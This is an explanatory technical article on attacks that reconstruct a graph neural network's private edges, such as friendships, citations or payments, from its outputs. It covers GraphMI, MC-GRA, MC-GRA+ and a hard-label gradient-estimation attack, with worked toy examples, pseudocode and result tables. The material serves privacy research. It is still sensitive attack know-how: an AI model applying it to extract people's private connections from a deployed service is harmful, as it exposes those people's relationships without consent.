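# Reconstructing a graph neural network's private edges from predicted labels alone: gradient estimation and reinforcement learning

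## What the attacker sees and what they want to recover

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for networks, such as people and their friendships, papers and their citations, or bank accounts and the payments between them. It classifies each person, paper or account by combining that item's own data with the data of its neighbours. The connections may be private even when the rest of the data is public, as when someone publishes their age and home town but wants to keep their list of friends secret. A graph reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover such connections from a GNN trained on them.

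In *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the attacker submits graphs to the model and gets back only a predicted class for each node, without confidence scores. They proposed one attack that estimates gradients from changes in the predicted classes and another that trains a reinforcement-learning agent to add edges one at a time.

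### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. Each node also has features, which are numbers that describe it, and each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds one node's features. A node's label is the class the model should predict. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citations. Each paper has 1,433 features that describe the words in it, and its label is one of seven research subfields.

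A GNN works by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own vector and puts the result through a learned transformation. After two layers, a node's vector depends on everything up to two steps away. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the design that Zhang and colleagues mostly attack, the graph convolutional network (GCN). With two layers it is

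$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

Kipf and Welling build $\hat{A}$ from the adjacency matrix by first putting a 1 in every diagonal entry, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. They then divide the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, itself included. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities that sum to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

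Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the nodes whose labels the trainer has. This loss grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The private edges are used in every training step, so they affect the final weights. But the weight matrices have the same shape for any graph, with one row per feature in $W^{(0)}$ and one column per class in $W^{(1)}$. The trained weights therefore work on any graph whose nodes have the right features, so an attacker can try invented graphs.

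The edges can make a large difference to predictions. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used only the features scored 0.559, and a two-layer GCN scored 0.798.

### One prediction on four nodes

This example uses a toy GCN with two classes, A and B, and two features per node. Both weight matrices are the identity, so the first feature counts towards class A and the second towards class B. Node 1 has features (1, 0), node 2 has (0, 0.5), and nodes 3 and 4 both have (0, 1).

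Suppose first that the graph has two edges, 1–2 and 3–4. Every node then has two neighbours, counting itself, and every nonzero entry of $\hat{A}$ is 1/2. The first layer gives node 2 the average of its own features and those of node 1, which is (0.5, 0.25). Node 1 gets the same vector, so the second layer does not change node 2's vector. Softmax then gives node 2 a probability of 0.56 for class A. The four predicted labels are A, A, B, B.

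Now add the edge 2–3. Nodes 2 and 3 each have three neighbours, counting themselves. The entry of $\hat{A}$ for the pair 2–3 is 1/3, and the entry for 1–2 drops from 1/2 to $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. After the first layer, nodes 1, 2 and 3 have the vectors (0.50, 0.20), (0.41, 0.50) and (0, 0.91). The second layer gives node 2

$$0.41\,(0.50,\ 0.20) + 0.33\,(0.41,\ 0.50) + 0.33\,(0,\ 0.91) \approx (0.34,\ 0.55).$$

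The probability of class A falls to 0.45 and node 2 switches to class B. The other three nodes keep their labels, so the output is now A, B, B, B.

Flips like this one are the only feedback a hard-label attacker gets, and they are ambiguous. A graph with no edges also produces A, B, B, B, because the model labels node 2 as B when it has no neighbours. So does a graph with a triangle on nodes 2, 3 and 4 and no edges to node 1. Some overlap is unavoidable here because four nodes allow 64 different graphs but only 16 different sets of labels.

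### The reconstruction problem

In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker has the features $X$, the vector of node labels $Y$ and access to the trained model $f$, and tries to produce an estimate $\tilde{A}$ that is as similar as possible to the true adjacency matrix $A$. Because $A$ is secret, the attacker cannot measure that similarity, but they can run the model on a candidate graph and check whether it predicts the labels they already know. The attacks rely on the hope that a graph which reproduces the labels will resemble the graph used in training.

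The attacker cannot feasibly try every graph, because $N$ nodes allow $2^{N(N-1)/2}$ of them (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Homophily*). Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes (calculated from its published node count), so the number of candidate graphs has more than a million digits.

The hard-label attacker does not start from nothing, though. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues the attacker has:

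- **The features of every node.** Some datasets have none, such as Polblogs, a network of political blogs. There each node gets a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that serves as an ID.
- **The label of every node.** These are the true classes, which the attacker compares with the model's predictions.
- **An estimate of edge density**, the share of all node pairs that an edge joins. It sets how many edges to put in the final graph. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking it from public graphs in the same domain, but by default their experiments use the true value.
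- **An interface that accepts any graph** on these nodes and returns one predicted label per node.

Zhang and colleagues call this the strictest setting, and the model does reveal little, but the attacker already knows a lot. The target models were trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes, while the attacker has the labels of all of them. In a social network, the attacker would already have every user's profile and class, and would be missing only the friendships. Zhang and colleagues also tested a less informed attacker on Cora, and with 20% of the labels the attack still scored above 80% on both of their accuracy measures. But that test used GraphMI, their attack with full access to the model, and did not cover the two hard-label attacks.

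The density estimate may also be unreliable. Published node and edge counts give a density of about 0.15% for Cora and about 12% for a network of Brazilian airports, so an attacker who estimates density from a public graph in the wrong domain could be off by a factor of 80. In the toy example, knowing the correct density (three of the six pairs are edges) would rule out the empty graph but would not distinguish the path 1–2–3–4 from the triangle.

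### Who supplies the graph

"Query access to a GNN" can mean two different things, and readers can easily mistake results about one for results about the other.

In the first arrangement, the caller supplies the graph. The attacker submits an invented adjacency matrix $B$ with the features and receives the model's predictions for $B$. The model does not use the private matrix $A$ to compute these predictions, so they can reveal information about $A$ only through the weights, which were shaped by training on $A$. Both hard-label attacks of Zhang and colleagues work this way.

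In the second arrangement, the server holds the private graph, and the caller sends only features or node IDs. The server uses the real edges to compute each answer, so $A$ directly affects everything the attacker receives. *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an internet company with two divisions. One has data on how users interact, the other on how they behave, and privacy rules stop the first from sharing its data. The first division instead trains a GNN, and the second sends in user features and receives prediction scores. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) assumes a simpler query, in which the caller gives a node's ID and gets its class probabilities. Its example is a security company that builds a fake-account detector for a social network and receives some of the detector's predictions for debugging. Attacks on server-held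 graphs can exploit the use of real edges in each calculation, which the attacks of Zhang and colleagues cannot do.

Commercial tools exist for both arrangements. GraphStorm is an open-source library for training GNNs and running them as online services. In its *Specification of Real-time Inference Request and Response*, the caller sends a list of nodes with their features, a list of edges, and the target nodes to classify. This is very close to the interface Zhang and colleagues assume, except that the reply contains a score for every class. (The documentation calls these scores logits, which are raw scores before softmax, but the 14 numbers for the first paper node in its sample reply sum to one, as probabilities do.) GraphStorm's *Real-time Inference on Amazon SageMaker* recommends extracting the submitted subgraph from a graph database, so a legitimate caller already has access to the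 edges around the target. An attacker would have to be someone who can reach the model but not the database.

Amazon's Neptune, a graph database, is closer to the second arrangement. In the examples in AWS's *Gremlin node classification queries in Neptune ML*, the caller names nodes such as "movie_1" and receives a genre for each, with a confidence score only on request. AWS's *Amazon Neptune Database now integrates with GraphStorm for scalable graph machine learning* (2025) announces prediction services that fetch a node's neighbourhood from Neptune on demand, for uses such as fraud detection. If outside callers can name only the target node, the operator's system supplies the edges.

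The hard-label attacks need a service that accepts a graph from the caller and returns only labels, and neither product, as documented, does both. GraphStorm accepts the caller's graph but returns scores, while Neptune can return only labels but uses its own graph. An operator could easily create the combination by filtering a GraphStorm service's output down to the top class, and might do so to protect privacy.

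### How much of the model the attacker can see

Apart from who supplies the graph, attacks differ in how much of the model they need.

With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute exact gradients, which measure how the loss would change with a small change in any entry of the candidate adjacency matrix. Zhang and colleagues assume that this attacker has the weights but not the graph. In their example, a company sends its trained model to customers' devices, and a malicious client passes it on. But He and colleagues use the term differently, writing that white-box access already gives the graph away because the architecture often depends on it.

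With class-probability access, the attacker sees the probability of each class but not the weights. In the toy example, this attacker would see node 2's probability of class A fall from 0.56 to 0.45, as well as the smaller shifts in nodes that kept their labels. These probabilities can reveal a good deal even when the attacker provides no edges between nodes. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports attacks that submit each node's attributes alone, with a self-loop as the only edge, and these beat the baseline attack on most of the datasets.

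With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. If an edge lowers that class's probability from 0.56 to 0.51, the label stays the same and the attacker can't see the change. An attacker with more access can do anything a hard-label attacker can, since they can ignore the extra information.

### Scoring a reconstruction

An attack usually scores each pair of nodes, giving higher scores to pairs more likely to share an edge. Zhang and colleagues judge the resulting ranking with the standard measures AUC and average precision (AP).

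AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AP, or average precision, is the average of the precision measured at each true edge in the ranking, where precision is the share of pairs ranked at or above that edge that are true edges.

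The four-node graph has exactly six pairs. Suppose the true graph is the path 1–2–3–4 and an attack ranks the pairs like this:

| Rank | Pair | Score | True edge? | Precision at this edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | 3–4 | 0.8 | yes | 2/2 |
| 3 | 2–4 | 0.6 | no | |
| 4 | 1–2 | 0.5 | yes | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1–3 | 0.3 | no | |
| 6 | 1–4 | 0.1 | no | |

A true edge can be paired with a non-edge in nine ways. The true edge scores higher in eight of them, all except 1–2 against 2–4, so AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. AP is the average of 1, 1 and 0.75, or 0.92.

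The example has as many edges as non-edges, and so do the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who compare all the true edges with an equal number of randomly sampled non-edges. This ratio affects AP but not AUC. If each non-edge in the table were replaced by ten with the same score, AUC would stay at 0.89 and AP would fall to 0.74. Real graphs have far more than ten non-edges per edge.

### From drug doses to friendships

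These attacks on graphs apply an older idea called model inversion. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced it with models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The attacker could run the model and knew a patient's actual stable dose and some background, such as age, height and weight. They ran the model on every possible patient record that fit these facts, then weighted each record by how common its values were and how closely the model's dose matched the real one. The attacker guessed the genetic variant whose records had the most total weight. This guess was correct up to 22 percentage points more often than one based on population frequencies alone.

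Reconstructing edges is the same kind of problem, with node labels in place of the dose and edges in place of the genes, but the search is larger. One of the two genes in the warfarin study has three possible combinations of variants, so an attacker can check them all. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) introduced attacks that use the confidence values a model returns with its predictions. Some of these attacks recovered images of faces from neural networks. There are too many possible images to check each one, so the attacks used gradient descent, changing the image little by little until it fitted the model's output.

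Gradient descent suits pixels because their brightness can change slightly, whereas an edge is either present or absent. *GraphMI* (2021), an earlier paper from Zhang's group, handled this by letting each entry of the candidate adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, then sampling a graph of definite edges. He et al. had already stolen edges from GNNs by comparing class probabilities, but GraphMI built directly on the earlier inversion attacks and needed white-box access to compute its gradients. The 2022 paper removed that requirement with its two hard-label attacks. The hard-label setting has remained somewhat niche, and Zhou et al.'s 2026 table comparing graph reconstruction attacks by access level had no entry for it.

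## Optimising the adjacency matrix with full access to the model

A hard-label attacker cannot run GraphMI, but the gradient-estimation attack keeps GraphMI's update rule and most of its loss. Zhang and colleagues judge both of their hard-label attacks by how close the results come to GraphMI's.

GraphMI keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to change a candidate graph until the model's predictions on it fit the labels the attacker knows. In ordinary training, gradient descent changes the weights while the graph stays fixed.

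### The loss

GraphMI looks for the candidate graph that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i \;+\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s \;+\; \beta\,\lVert a\rVert_2 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. To get $\ell_i$, the attacker runs the model on the candidate graph and takes minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to node $i$'s known label. The term falls as the model becomes more confident in the known labels, even when its predictions don't change. For example, a candidate edge that raises the probability of the known label from 0.38 to 0.40 lowers the loss, even though the model still predicts the wrong label.

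The second term penalises edges between nodes with different features:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\left\lVert \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its number of neighbours. Joining two papers that use nearly the same words costs little, and joining two unrelated papers costs more. Dividing by the square root of the degree keeps well-connected nodes from dominating the sum. The term assumes that neighbours resemble each other, and Zhang and colleagues left graphs where they don't to future work.

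The third term is a sparsity penalty. The vector $a$ lists the entries of the candidate adjacency matrix, and its norm $\lVert a\rVert_2$ grows as edges get more numerous or stronger. This kind of penalty shrinks large entries more than small ones, so it is not very good at removing many weak edges.

### Edges between 0 and 1

Friendships and citations in these datasets have no direction, so the adjacency matrix is symmetric and the attacker needs only the $N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal. GraphMI stores them in a vector $a$ and lets each take any value from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.3 means the two nodes receive each other's vectors at 0.3 times the strength of a full edge, before the GCN's normalisation. The model can process such a graph unmodified because it only multiplies by the matrix.

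The search starts with every entry at zero and repeats the update

$$a^{t+1} = P_{[0,1]}\left[a^{t} - \eta\, g^{t}\right],$$

where $g^t$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The projection $P_{[0,1]}$ resets any negative entry to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1. By default Zhang and colleagues take 100 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.0001$.

Because $a$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, the computation per step grows with the square of the number of nodes. The largest dataset used, a collection of molecules called AIDS, has 31,385 atoms. Treating it as one graph would require 492 million variables (calculated from the published node count).

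### One step on four nodes

This example uses the toy GCN from the previous section, with features (1, 0) for node 1, (0, 0.5) for node 2 and (0, 1) for nodes 3 and 4. The true edges are 1–2 and 3–4. The attacker knows the labels A, A, B, B and starts from an empty graph. On that graph, the model classifies nodes 1, 3 and 4 correctly but gets node 2 wrong, giving it a probability of only 0.38 for class A.

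Adding a small weight $\varepsilon$ to the edge 1–2 pulls the two nodes' class scores towards each other. Node 2 moves towards class A, and its loss falls at a rate of 1.87 per unit of edge weight. Node 1 moves away from class A, and its loss rises at a rate of 0.81. The average over the four nodes is $(-1.87 + 0.81)/4 \approx -0.265$, so strengthening this edge lowers the loss. The same calculation for all six pairs gives:

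| Pair | Cross-entropy gradient | Smoothness gradient | Entry after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −0.265 | +0.001 | 0.026 |
| 1–3, 1–4 | +0.538 | +0.002 | 0 (clipped from −0.054) |
| 2–3, 2–4 | +0.223 | +0.0003 | 0 (clipped from −0.022) |
| 3–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Degrees here count each node as its own neighbour, since the smoothness penalty would otherwise divide by zero on an empty graph. The sparsity penalty contributes nothing at the starting point.)

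The step raises the value of the correct edge 1–2 and leaves the four wrong edges at zero. Node 2's probability of class A rises from 0.38 to 0.40. But the other true edge, 3–4, gets no gradient because nodes 3 and 4 have identical features, so averaging them doesn't change the model's predictions. The search also can't distinguish between nodes with the same features and label. If a fifth node matched node 1 in both, the pairs 1–2 and 5–2 would receive the same gradient.

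At the default $\alpha$, the smoothness penalty has little effect in this example, but it can matter a great deal on a large graph because the cross-entropy is averaged over nodes while the penalty is summed over pairs. If nodes 1 and 2 were in a graph of Cora's size, the cross-entropy gradient for their pair would shrink to about −0.0004. The penalty's +0.001 would outweigh it, and the entry would stay at zero. The actual balance on Cora also depends on how the word features are scaled.

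### Rescoring the pairs and drawing a graph

GraphMI does not use the result of the search directly. It passes the optimised matrix through a graph auto-encoder, a model that turns each node into a vector and then predicts edges from the vectors. The encoder here is the target model itself, cut off at its penultimate layer. In a two-layer GCN, that means the hidden vectors after the first layer. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, the new edge scores are

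$$A = \mathrm{sigmoid}(ZZ^{\top}).$$

The score for a pair is high when the two hidden vectors are long and point the same way.

Suppose further steps on the toy graph raise the entry for 1–2 to 1. Nodes 1 and 2 then both have the hidden vector (0.5, 0.25), and nodes 3 and 4 both have (0, 1). The new scores are 0.73 for 3–4, 0.58 for 1–2 and 0.56 for each of the four wrong pairs. The ranking is now perfect, and it includes 3–4, the edge that the gradient could not detect. However, the auto-encoder scores 3–4 highly only because the two nodes look alike, and would do so even if the true graph had no edge there. The ranking also depends on how far the search got. After only the one step above, 2–3 and 2–4 would still rank ahead of 1–2.

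In the last stage, GraphMI rescales the scores to sum to one and uses them as probabilities for sampling edges. It samples 20 graphs, each with as many edges as the estimated density implies, and keeps the one with the lowest attack loss. On the toy graph, a single sample of two edges is the true pair about 8% of the time, but 20 samples include it at least once about 82% of the time. GraphMI then selects it, because the true pair has the lowest loss of any two-edge graph.

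Sampling edges from these scores doesn't scale well if one takes the published formulas literally. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every inner product is at least zero. Every sigmoid score is therefore between 0.5 and 1, so no pair can be more than twice as likely to be drawn as any other. On Cora, a sample of 5,429 edges would contain about 16 true edges on average even if the scores separated edges from non-edges perfectly (calculated from the published formulas and node counts). AUC and AP are unaffected because they use the ranking of the scores, not the sampled graph.

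The sampled graphs nevertheless did well in Zhang and colleagues' graph-level comparison. On Cora they scored 93.7% on the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which compares how often neighbourhood patterns occur in two graphs, and 99.9% on the distribution of betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths run through each node. Either the implementation sharpens the scores before sampling or these measures are too coarse to reveal wrong edges. The second explanation is plausible at least for betweenness, because the comparison sorts nodes into ten bins and nearly all the nodes in a large sparse graph would fall into the lowest one.

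Zhang and colleagues also found the attack robust to a wrong density estimate: "all metrics" stayed above 0.90 when the estimate was between a quarter of and four times the true value. These metrics are presumably the graph-level ones again, since GraphMI's AUC on Cora is already below 0.90.

### Results against simple baselines

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphMI on seven public datasets. Besides Cora and Polblogs, they used Citeseer, another citation network, and the USA and Brazil datasets, where nodes are airports, edges are commercial routes, and labels are the airports' levels of activity. They also used AIDS and Enzymes, which are collections of molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. They randomly selected the 10% of nodes with training labels, used another 20% for validation, and repeated each attack five times.

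Zhang and colleagues compared GraphMI with three simpler attacks. Attribute similarity scores each pair of nodes by the cosine similarity of their features and doesn't use the model. Embedding similarity does the same with the model's penultimate-layer vectors. They do not specify which graph they fed to the model to get these vectors. If it was the true graph, this baseline used information that is unavailable to GraphMI. The third baseline, MAP, adapts the 2015 model inversion attack of Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart to graphs. The table gives the AUC of each attack on a GCN, in percent.

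| Dataset | Attribute similarity | Embedding similarity | MAP | GraphMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Citeseer | 88.9 | 87.2 | 69.3 | 87.8 |
| Polblogs | – | 66.9 | 68.8 | 79.3 |
| USA | – | 64.8 | 59.4 | 80.6 |
| Brazil | – | 67.2 | 63.8 | 86.6 |
| AIDS | 73.1 | 74.0 | 64.2 | 80.2 |
| Enzymes | 56.4 | – | 61.7 | 67.8 |

The Enzymes row comes from the original *GraphMI* paper, which did not test embedding similarity. It also confirms the MAP figures for Polblogs, USA and Brazil. Attribute similarity does not apply to these three datasets because their nodes have one-hot IDs instead of features, and every pair of IDs is equally different.

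GraphMI's lead over the best baseline is largest on the featureless datasets, at 10 to 19 percentage points. On Cora the lead is 5 points. On Citeseer, attribute similarity scores 88.9 and GraphMI 87.8, so an attacker who has the features gains nothing from also having the model. Zhang and colleagues say this is because Citeseer has richer features, with 3,703 per document.

In the ablation, the auto-encoder looks like the more important half of the attack. Without it, AUC falls from 86.8 to 82.5 on Cora, from 87.8 to 85.6 on Citeseer and from 79.3 to 70.1 on Polblogs. The gradient search alone is only about one point better than the best baseline on Cora and Polblogs, and on Citeseer it is worse than both similarity baselines. Zhang and colleagues' ablation does not test the auto-encoder on an empty graph without the search, which would measure how much the optimisation adds.

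GraphMI scores over 80% on Cora with a fifth of the labels, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But the attack remains usable with few labels mostly because it still has the node features. Attribute similarity alone scores 80.3% on Cora, without any labels or access to the model.

GraphMI also worked on two other GNN designs, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It did best on GAT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model classifies better, its predictions depend more on the edges, which gives the attack more information about them.

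### Matching the model layer by layer

GraphMI has remained the standard example of a white-box attack. *ReconXF* (2025), which reconstructs graphs using published explanations of a model's predictions, still describes white-box attacks through GraphMI's three-part loss. However, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues introduced a stronger white-box attack, MC-GRA, in *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation* (2023).

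GraphMI compares the model's final output with the labels and ignores the hidden vectors that the earlier layers produce. Some services release these vectors or the class probabilities, and MC-GRA can use any of them that the attacker has obtained. It runs the target model on a candidate graph $\hat{A}$ and compares each stage of that run with the same stage of the original run on the private graph $A$. It searches for the $\hat{A}$ that maximises

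$$\alpha_p\, I(H_A; H_{\hat{A}}) + \alpha_o\, I(\hat{Y}_A; \hat{Y}_{\hat{A}}) + \alpha_s\, I(Y; \hat{Y}_{\hat{A}}) - \alpha_c\, R(\hat{A}).$$

$H$ is the hidden vectors, $\hat{Y}$ the class probabilities and $Y$ the true labels. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The final term penalises complex candidates, and the four $\alpha$ values are weights. If the attacker lacks one of the released quantities, its term is omitted. An attacker with only features and labels keeps the label term, which serves much the same purpose as GraphMI's cross-entropy.

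Mutual information between large sets of vectors is very hard to calculate, so MC-GRA replaces it with simpler similarity measures that have gradients. One is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which roughly measures whether nodes that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other.

The attack also differs in that it draws the candidate graph $\hat{A}$ from a probability distribution at each step and adds random noise, partly to stop it from matching the hidden vectors through the features alone. Zhou and colleagues tried three ways to represent the distribution. The simplest treats each entry as a free variable, as GraphMI does, and another gives each entry a learned mean and spread. The third uses a copy of the target GNN to generate a vector for each node, and the inner products of these vectors become edge probabilities. This is essentially GraphMI's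 auto-encoder moved inside the search and retrained at every step. It did by far the best on datasets with features. On Citeseer, free entries reached an AUC of only 58.0 and the mean-and-spread version 65.4, while MC-GRA's main results on that dataset are all above 90.

### How much MC-GRA gains

The 2023 paper includes a baseline that Zhang and colleagues did not. It scores each pair of nodes by feature similarity and by whether their labels match, then averages the two scores, without using the model. The table compares this baseline with the paper's rerun of GraphMI and with MC-GRA, again as AUC in percent.

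| Dataset | No model | GraphMI, re-run | MC-GRA, features and labels | MC-GRA, all released data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.9 | 81.2 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| Citeseer | 90.7 | 78.1 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Polblogs | 70.5 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| USA | 72.8 | 76.9 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Brazil | 61.3 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| AIDS | 52.2 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

The last column overstates MC-GRA's advantage over GraphMI, because it includes hidden vectors and class probabilities that the model computed on the private graph, which GraphMI doesn't use. The two middle columns give a fair comparison, since both attacks have the features and labels. There MC-GRA leads by 14 points on Citeseer, 8 on Cora, 7 on Brazil, 6 on USA and 5 on Polblogs, but has no lead on AIDS. It also led on samples from two larger datasets, by 76.1 to 49.4 on Enzymes and by 89.1 to 82.8 on OGB-Arxiv, another citation network.

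GraphMI scored lower in this re-run than in its own paper, sometimes much lower. On Brazil it dropped from 86.6 to 68.0, and MC-GRA's best result there, 80.0, is below GraphMI's original figure. The drop on AIDS from 80.2 to 57.5 is less surprising, since Zhou and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 1,429 atoms instead of 31,385. The size of MC-GRA's advantage therefore depends on which GraphMI result one trusts, although MC-GRA beats both on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and USA.

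The scores in the no-model column are higher than those of the re-run of GraphMI on Cora and Citeseer, and on Citeseer MC-GRA with the same information scores only one point higher than using no model. In another experiment on Cora, Zhou and colleagues attacked a six-layer GraphSAGE model that classified just 14.5% of nodes correctly, about the rate of random guessing among seven classes. MC-GRA scored 84.0, almost exactly what features and labels give without a model. With a working two-layer GCN it scored 89.5, so a good model appears to add around five points on this dataset. On the featureless graphs the model adds more, between 10 and 14 points over labels alone.

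Extra data from the private run does not always help either. On USA, MC-GRA scored 91.3 with the class probabilities alone and 87.0 with the hidden vectors and labels added. More information cannot hurt an ideal attacker, so this drop reflects the difficulty of balancing several terms in one optimisation. In the ablation, removing the hidden-layer term does the most damage on Cora, where AUC falls from 90.5 to 82.9, but on USA and AIDS the output terms matter most.

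### MC-GRA+

Much of the same team extended the attack in *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou and colleagues, June 2026), which matches every hidden layer the attacker has obtained against the same layer of the candidate's run. To justify this, they prove that the mutual information between the two runs never rises from one hidden layer to the next. Both runs begin with the same features, and each layer can lose shared information but cannot restore it. An attacker who compares only the outputs may therefore have a weaker signal than one who also compares the early layers.

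The new variant, MC-GRA+, is for graphs whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes, where GraphMI's preference for similar neighbours favours the wrong edges. It adds a term that rewards edges between nodes with different predicted classes. For two nodes with class probabilities $p$ and $q$, the reward is $1 - p\cdot q$. If the model gives one node (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the reward is 0.82, and if it gives both (0.9, 0.1), the reward is 0.18. The attacker needs the model's class probabilities for this, and without them MC-GRA+ reduces to MC-GRA. The reward can also favour the wrong edges when the model's predictions are poor, which is common for standard GNNs on graphs of this type.

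Zhou and colleagues tested the attacks on nine datasets, adding three small networks of university web pages in which fewer than one in five links join pages of the same class. MC-GRA and MC-GRA+ recovered edges more accurately than GraphMI on every dataset, with the largest relative gains on graphs where edges tend to join nodes of different classes.

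## Estimating the gradient from changes in predicted labels

In the gradient-estimation attack (GE), the attacker changes the candidate graph slightly in many random directions, queries the model to see whether any predicted labels change, and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient. This is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses only a function's values and not its derivatives.

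Zhang and colleagues report that GE reached an AUC of 84.5 on Cora, only 2.3 points below GraphMI. That result is hard to explain from the attack as they describe it, because on a graph of Cora's size the estimated gradient should be almost entirely noise, and the loss GE uses has no useful gradient to estimate.

### Replacing the cross-entropy with the error rate

A hard-label attacker can't calculate GraphMI's cross-entropy term without class probabilities, so GE uses the error rate instead:

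$$E(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(a) \neq y_i\right].$$

Here $a$ is the vector of candidate edges, $f_i(a)$ is the label the model predicts for node $i$ given those edges, and $y_i$ is the label the attacker knows. The bracket is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The error rate is much coarser than the cross-entropy. On Cora it can take only 2,709 values, and the smallest possible change is 1/2,708, or about 0.0004. In the toy example, GraphMI's first step lowered the cross-entropy but would have left the error rate at 1/4.

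The true graph does not necessarily have the lowest error rate. The GCN that Zhang and colleagues attacked on Cora misclassifies about 20% of nodes even with all the correct edges. A candidate graph can have a lower error rate than the true one if it connects those nodes to others that shift their predictions towards their known classes.

The smoothness and sparsity penalties don't involve the model, so the attacker can calculate them without any queries.

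### The two-point estimate

To estimate the gradient at $a$, the attacker draws a random direction $u$, which is a vector of length 1 with one entry for each pair of nodes. They query the model with two graphs, $a + \mu u$ and $a - \mu u$, where $\mu$ is a small step. The difference in loss, divided by $2\mu$, measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction $u$. The attacker repeats this for $q$ directions and combines them:

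$$\hat{g}(a) = \frac{d}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\mathcal{L}(a+\mu u_j)-\mathcal{L}(a-\mu u_j)}{2\mu}\,u_j .$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the attack loss with the error rate in place of the cross-entropy, and $d = N(N-1)/2$ is the number of pairs.

The factor $d$ corrects for how little of the gradient one direction captures. If the loss is smooth with gradient $g$, its slope along $u$ is approximately $g \cdot u$, so each direction contributes about $(g\cdot u)\,u$. Averaged over all directions, this equals $g/d$, and multiplying by $d$ recovers $g$. An estimate from a single direction is very noisy, so the attacker uses several.

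Zhang and colleagues give the formula but no step-by-step algorithm for this attack. If GE otherwise follows GraphMI's search, it runs like this with their default settings:

```
set every entry of a to 0
repeat 100 times:
    set g to 0
    repeat q = 100 times:
        draw a random direction u of length 1
        query the model with a + 0.01u and a - 0.01u
        D = loss(a + 0.01u) - loss(a - 0.01u)
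        g = g + (d/q) * (D / 0.02) * u
    a = a - 0.1 * g
    set entries below 0 to 0, and entries above 1 to 1
return a
```

### Two directions on four nodes

The toy graph has true edges 1–2 and 3–4 and known labels A, A, B, B. On an empty candidate graph, the model gets only node 2 wrong. To correct it using edge 1–2 alone, the attacker has to raise that edge's weight above 0.268. Perturbations of length 0.01 are far too small to change any label, so both queries in each pair return the same labels and the estimated gradient is zero. The penalties only push edge weights down, so the attack never leaves the empty graph. GraphMI moves away from the same starting point on its first step.

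Suppose instead that the search has reached a weight of 0.264 on the edge 1–2, with every other weight still zero. The attacker tries two directions, each nonzero only for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4.

| Direction (1–2, 3–4) | Weights of 1–2 queried | Node 2's probability of class A | Node 2's label | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | 0.270 and 0.258 | 0.5006 and 0.4973 | A and B | −0.25 |
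| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.2668 and 0.2612 | 0.4997 and 0.4982 | B and B | 0 |

Both directions change node 2's probability, but only the first flips a label, so the attacker learns nothing from the second.

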